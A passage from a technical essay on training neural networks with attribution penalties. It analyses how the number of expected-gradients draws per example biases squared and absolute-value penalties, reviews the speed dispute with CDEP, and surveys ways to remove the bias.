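Expected gradients with k draws per example comes close to that. The software shifts the batch by one position, so that each example gets its neighbour as a baseline, and repeats this with other shifts until every example has k baselines. This loads no extra data as long as k is smaller than the batch size. With k = 1, each example needs one extra gradient evaluation per step, and every training example serves as a baseline once per epoch (one pass through the training data).

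Erion and colleagues used different values of k for different tasks:

| Task | What the penalty encourages | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Similar attributions for neighbouring pixels | 1 | 85% accuracy instead of 93%, but more than double the unpenalised accuracy under heavy noise |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Similar attributions for neighbouring pixels | 1 | 98.4% accuracy instead of 99.3%, but more robust to noise |
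| Drug response in leukaemia, from gene expression | Similar attributions for related genes | 10 | Better predictions than without the penalty |
| Ten-year survival, with 100 training patients | Large attributions for only a few features | 100 | Better predictions from fewer features than with standard penalties |

The large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing λ to allow a drop of up to 10%. With a limit of 1%, accuracy was 92.5%, but the gain in robustness was modest, about the same as from penalising plain gradients.

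These results show that one draw can train a useful model, but not how much a larger k would have helped, because each task uses only one value of k. In the survival experiment, k equals the number of training patients, so every patient can serve as a baseline and nearly all the remaining noise comes from α.

### The dispute over speed and memory

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposed a competing penalty called CDEP. It uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output, layer by layer, into the part due to a chosen group of features and the rest. It computes this split during the forward pass, so training doesn't need the gradient of a gradient.

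Rieger and colleagues ran their main test on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contain coloured patches and none of the cancerous ones do, so an ordinary network learns to rely on them. They penalised the patches' importance, but left expected gradients out of this test because of its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

Erion and colleagues reran the test with the published code and found the opposite. When they trained the whole network, a VGG-16, expected gradients was faster than CDEP and used less memory. Rieger and colleagues had trained only the final layers, which makes it possible to compute the earlier layers' results once and reuse them. Expected gradients can't reuse them because each draw needs a gradient with respect to the pixels at a new interpolation point.

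Erion and colleagues blame "errors in the re-implementation" of their method, but their own supplement mostly points to the frozen layers, which Rieger and colleagues describe openly and count as an advantage of CDEP. The supplement also suggests that Rieger and colleagues may have set k too high, without showing that they did. Each side seems to be right about its own setup. Rieger and colleagues' timings for a small digit classifier also show no speed advantage for CDEP:

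| Penalty | Seconds per epoch | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 GB |
| Plain gradient | 11.2 | 0.046 GB |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 GB |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 GB |

The number of attributions also matters, because CDEP needs a separate forward pass for each group of features. A smoothness penalty over all pixels would therefore need one pass per pixel. Erion and colleagues acknowledge that CDEP will probably be faster when there are only a few groups and the user is retraining only part of a suitable network.

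### Does the noise average out?

Erion and colleagues argue that one draw is enough because the noise averages out over many training examples. They point out that an epoch uses tens of thousands of draws, far more than the 200 they used for their benchmark. But each input gets only one draw per epoch, and the model has changed by the next epoch, so the draws never produce a converged attribution map for any input. Any averaging has to happen in the updates to θ.

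One draw per step can be enough if the penalty is linear in the attributions, such as the attribution of a single feature. One draw then gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty and its gradient, so the updates point in the right direction on average. If the steps are small, the noise in successive updates largely cancels. Ordinary training relies on the same effect when it estimates the loss from a small batch.

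None of the penalties above is linear. Take a squared penalty, and let φ be the exact attribution and σ² the variance of a single-draw value. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so with k independent draws

E[(average of k draws)²] = φ² + σ²/k

The extra term σ²/k appears at every step, so further training doesn't average it away. Training with k = 1 minimises φ² + σ², which penalises both the attribution and the variance of the single-draw value. Liu and Avci's squared penalty has no such term because integrated gradients uses a fixed grid.

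In the running example, f(x) = x² at x = 1 with uniform baselines, φ² is 4/9 and σ² is 7/45, so the penalty from one draw averages 0.6, 35% above the correct value of 0.444.

If the only effect were to make the penalty 35% larger, a smaller λ would correct it. But the variance term can also change which model training arrives at. Suppose the model is f(x) = θx² and we want its attribution at x = 1 to be 2/3, so the penalty is the squared distance from that target. The exact attribution is 2θ/3, so the right answer is θ = 1. With k draws, the expected penalty is

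(2θ/3 − 2/3)² + 7θ²/(45k)

which is smallest at θ = 20/(20 + 7/k).

| Draws k | θ after training on the penalty alone | Exact attribution of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.494 |
| 10 | 0.966 | 0.644 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.664 |
| Exact attributions | 1 | 0.667 |

With one draw, the trained model's attribution is 26% below the target, no matter how long training lasts. A smaller θ makes the draws less noisy, and less noise lowers the penalty.

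### Absolute values and ratios

As in plotted maps, noise can also inflate absolute values, but only when draws differ in sign. In the running example, no draw is negative, so the average absolute value is exactly 2/3. In the earlier cancellation example, where each draw is either 10 or −9, the exact attribution is 0.5, but the average absolute value of one draw is 9.5.

The smoothness penalty takes absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours have equal exact attributions, but the difference between their single-draw values is roughly normal with standard deviation s, the expected penalty with k draws is about 0.8s/√k instead of zero. With k = 1, training therefore pushes the model to make every single-draw map smooth, including the parts that come from edges in the baseline photograph.

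On CIFAR-10 the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Erion and colleagues divide each attribution map by its standard deviation before measuring smoothness, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions. Noise increases both the differences between neighboring pixels and the standard deviation. Speckled noise makes the scaled map look rougher, but noise that varies smoothly across the image could make it look smoother.

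The survival penalty rewards a model for concentrating its attributions in a few features. It uses each feature's average absolute attribution, so noise would make weak features look more important than they are. The effect should be small with k = 100. A feature that the model ignores has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is zero in every draw and adds no bias.

### When penalising the variance does no harm

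The variance term often helps when the aim is to stop a model from using a feature. In a linear model with weight w, a feature with variance v has an average squared attribution of w²v over the training data. With k draws, the expected penalty is w²v(1 + 1/k), so using one draw doubles it from w²v to 2w²v, just as doubling λ would. Erion and colleagues searched for λ on CIFAR-10 in steps of a factor of ten, so a doubling would be small compared with the spacing of their search.

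There is also a case for penalising the variance on purpose. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a model's reliance on a concept, such as an applicant's gender when it screens résumés. One of their measures replaces the concept's value inside the network with the value from another example, records how much the output changes, and squares each change before averaging.

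Suppose switching the gender raises the score in half of the comparisons and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average change is zero, so averaging before squaring would give no penalty, even though the score depends on gender. Squaring each change before averaging gives a positive penalty. A single random draw gives an unbiased estimate of this average square, so k = 1 adds no bias if the average square is the intended objective.

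Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalise the largest gradient of the irrelevant features near each training input in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They report 20% fewer test errors than with earlier methods. One version of their method estimates the maximum from randomly perturbed copies of the input. A few copies will usually miss the true maximum, so here a small sample makes the penalty too low.

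Other recent work has avoided the sampling question. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses the plain gradient by default as its training signal, and *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses integrated gradients.

### What happens when k increases

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) repeated the survival experiment with different values of k on 200 random training sets of 100 patients, and the predictions improved as k increased. They had tuned λ with one draw and kept that value for larger k, so the comparison probably favoured k = 1.

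The improvement could come from less noise in the updates or from a smaller bias, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment is also a hard test for the averaging argument because all 100 patients fit into one batch, so the 100 epochs in Erion and colleagues' setup amount to only 100 updates. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gets about 390 updates per epoch.

Hesse and colleagues also offer a way to avoid sampling. They remove the constants that each layer of a ReLU network adds, so that doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all along the path from an all-zero baseline, so one gradient evaluation gives the exact integrated gradients. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match this method on the survival data, and did slightly better with more.

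In their timing test on a larger network, ResNet-50, training with 32 draws took 130 times as long per step as their method, well above the factor of 32 that the number of gradient evaluations would suggest. It also used 3.5 times as much memory. Removing the constants lowered that network's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 92.6% to 91.1%. The all-zero baseline also means that features with a value of zero again receive no attribution.

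### Removing the bias

For a squared penalty, two independent draws for the same input are enough to remove the variance term, just as two points per path were enough to estimate the between-baseline variance. *Learning Neural Antiderivatives* (Rubab, Nsampi and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem for networks that learn integrals. The chain rule makes the gradient of the loss a product of two factors, and using the same random draws for both causes a bias that grows with the variance. To avoid this bias, they use separate draws for each factor.

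For the squared attribution, the gradient with respect to θ is 2φ∇φ. One draw can estimate φ and a second can estimate ∇φ. Only the second needs the gradient of a gradient, so using two draws should take less than twice the computation of one. In the example with a target of 2/3, using two draws would bring θ to 1 on average, though the updates would be noisier than with exact attributions.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this "double sampling". *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) does it with two separate sets of simulated runs, while *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (2020) avoids the second sample by rewriting the square as

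φ² = max over v of (2vφ − v²)

For a fixed v, the expression in brackets is linear in φ, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate. Training adjusts v along with the model, and the best v is φ, so v acts as a running estimate of the attribution. The noise then averages out over the steps before the squaring, as the argument for k = 1 requires. Storing one v for each of the survival model's 118 features would be easy, but penalizing every pixel of every training image would require storing billions of them for a large image collection.

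For other smooth penalties, *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions* (2024) constructs unbiased estimates of both the function and its gradient. The smoothness and sparsity penalties use the absolute value, which has a corner at zero, so they would first need a smooth approximation. Using a larger k is simpler and also reduces the bias for these penalties, but doesn't eliminate it.

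### One draw for a finished prediction

Training can use a very noisy signal because the noise averages out over thousands of updates. A map that explains a single prediction gets no such averaging, so the same reasoning doesn't justify computing it from one draw. In the running example, the standard error of one draw is 59% of the attribution.

Hesse and colleagues compared single-draw expected gradients with 128-step integrated gradients on AlexNet, an image classifier. They blurred parts of each image in order of attribution and recorded how the model's output or accuracy changed. On their four measures, the single-draw maps scored only 11% to 57% of the way from random attributions to integrated gradients. Erion and colleagues trained their models with k = 1 but used 100 draws to make attribution maps of digits and objects from those models.
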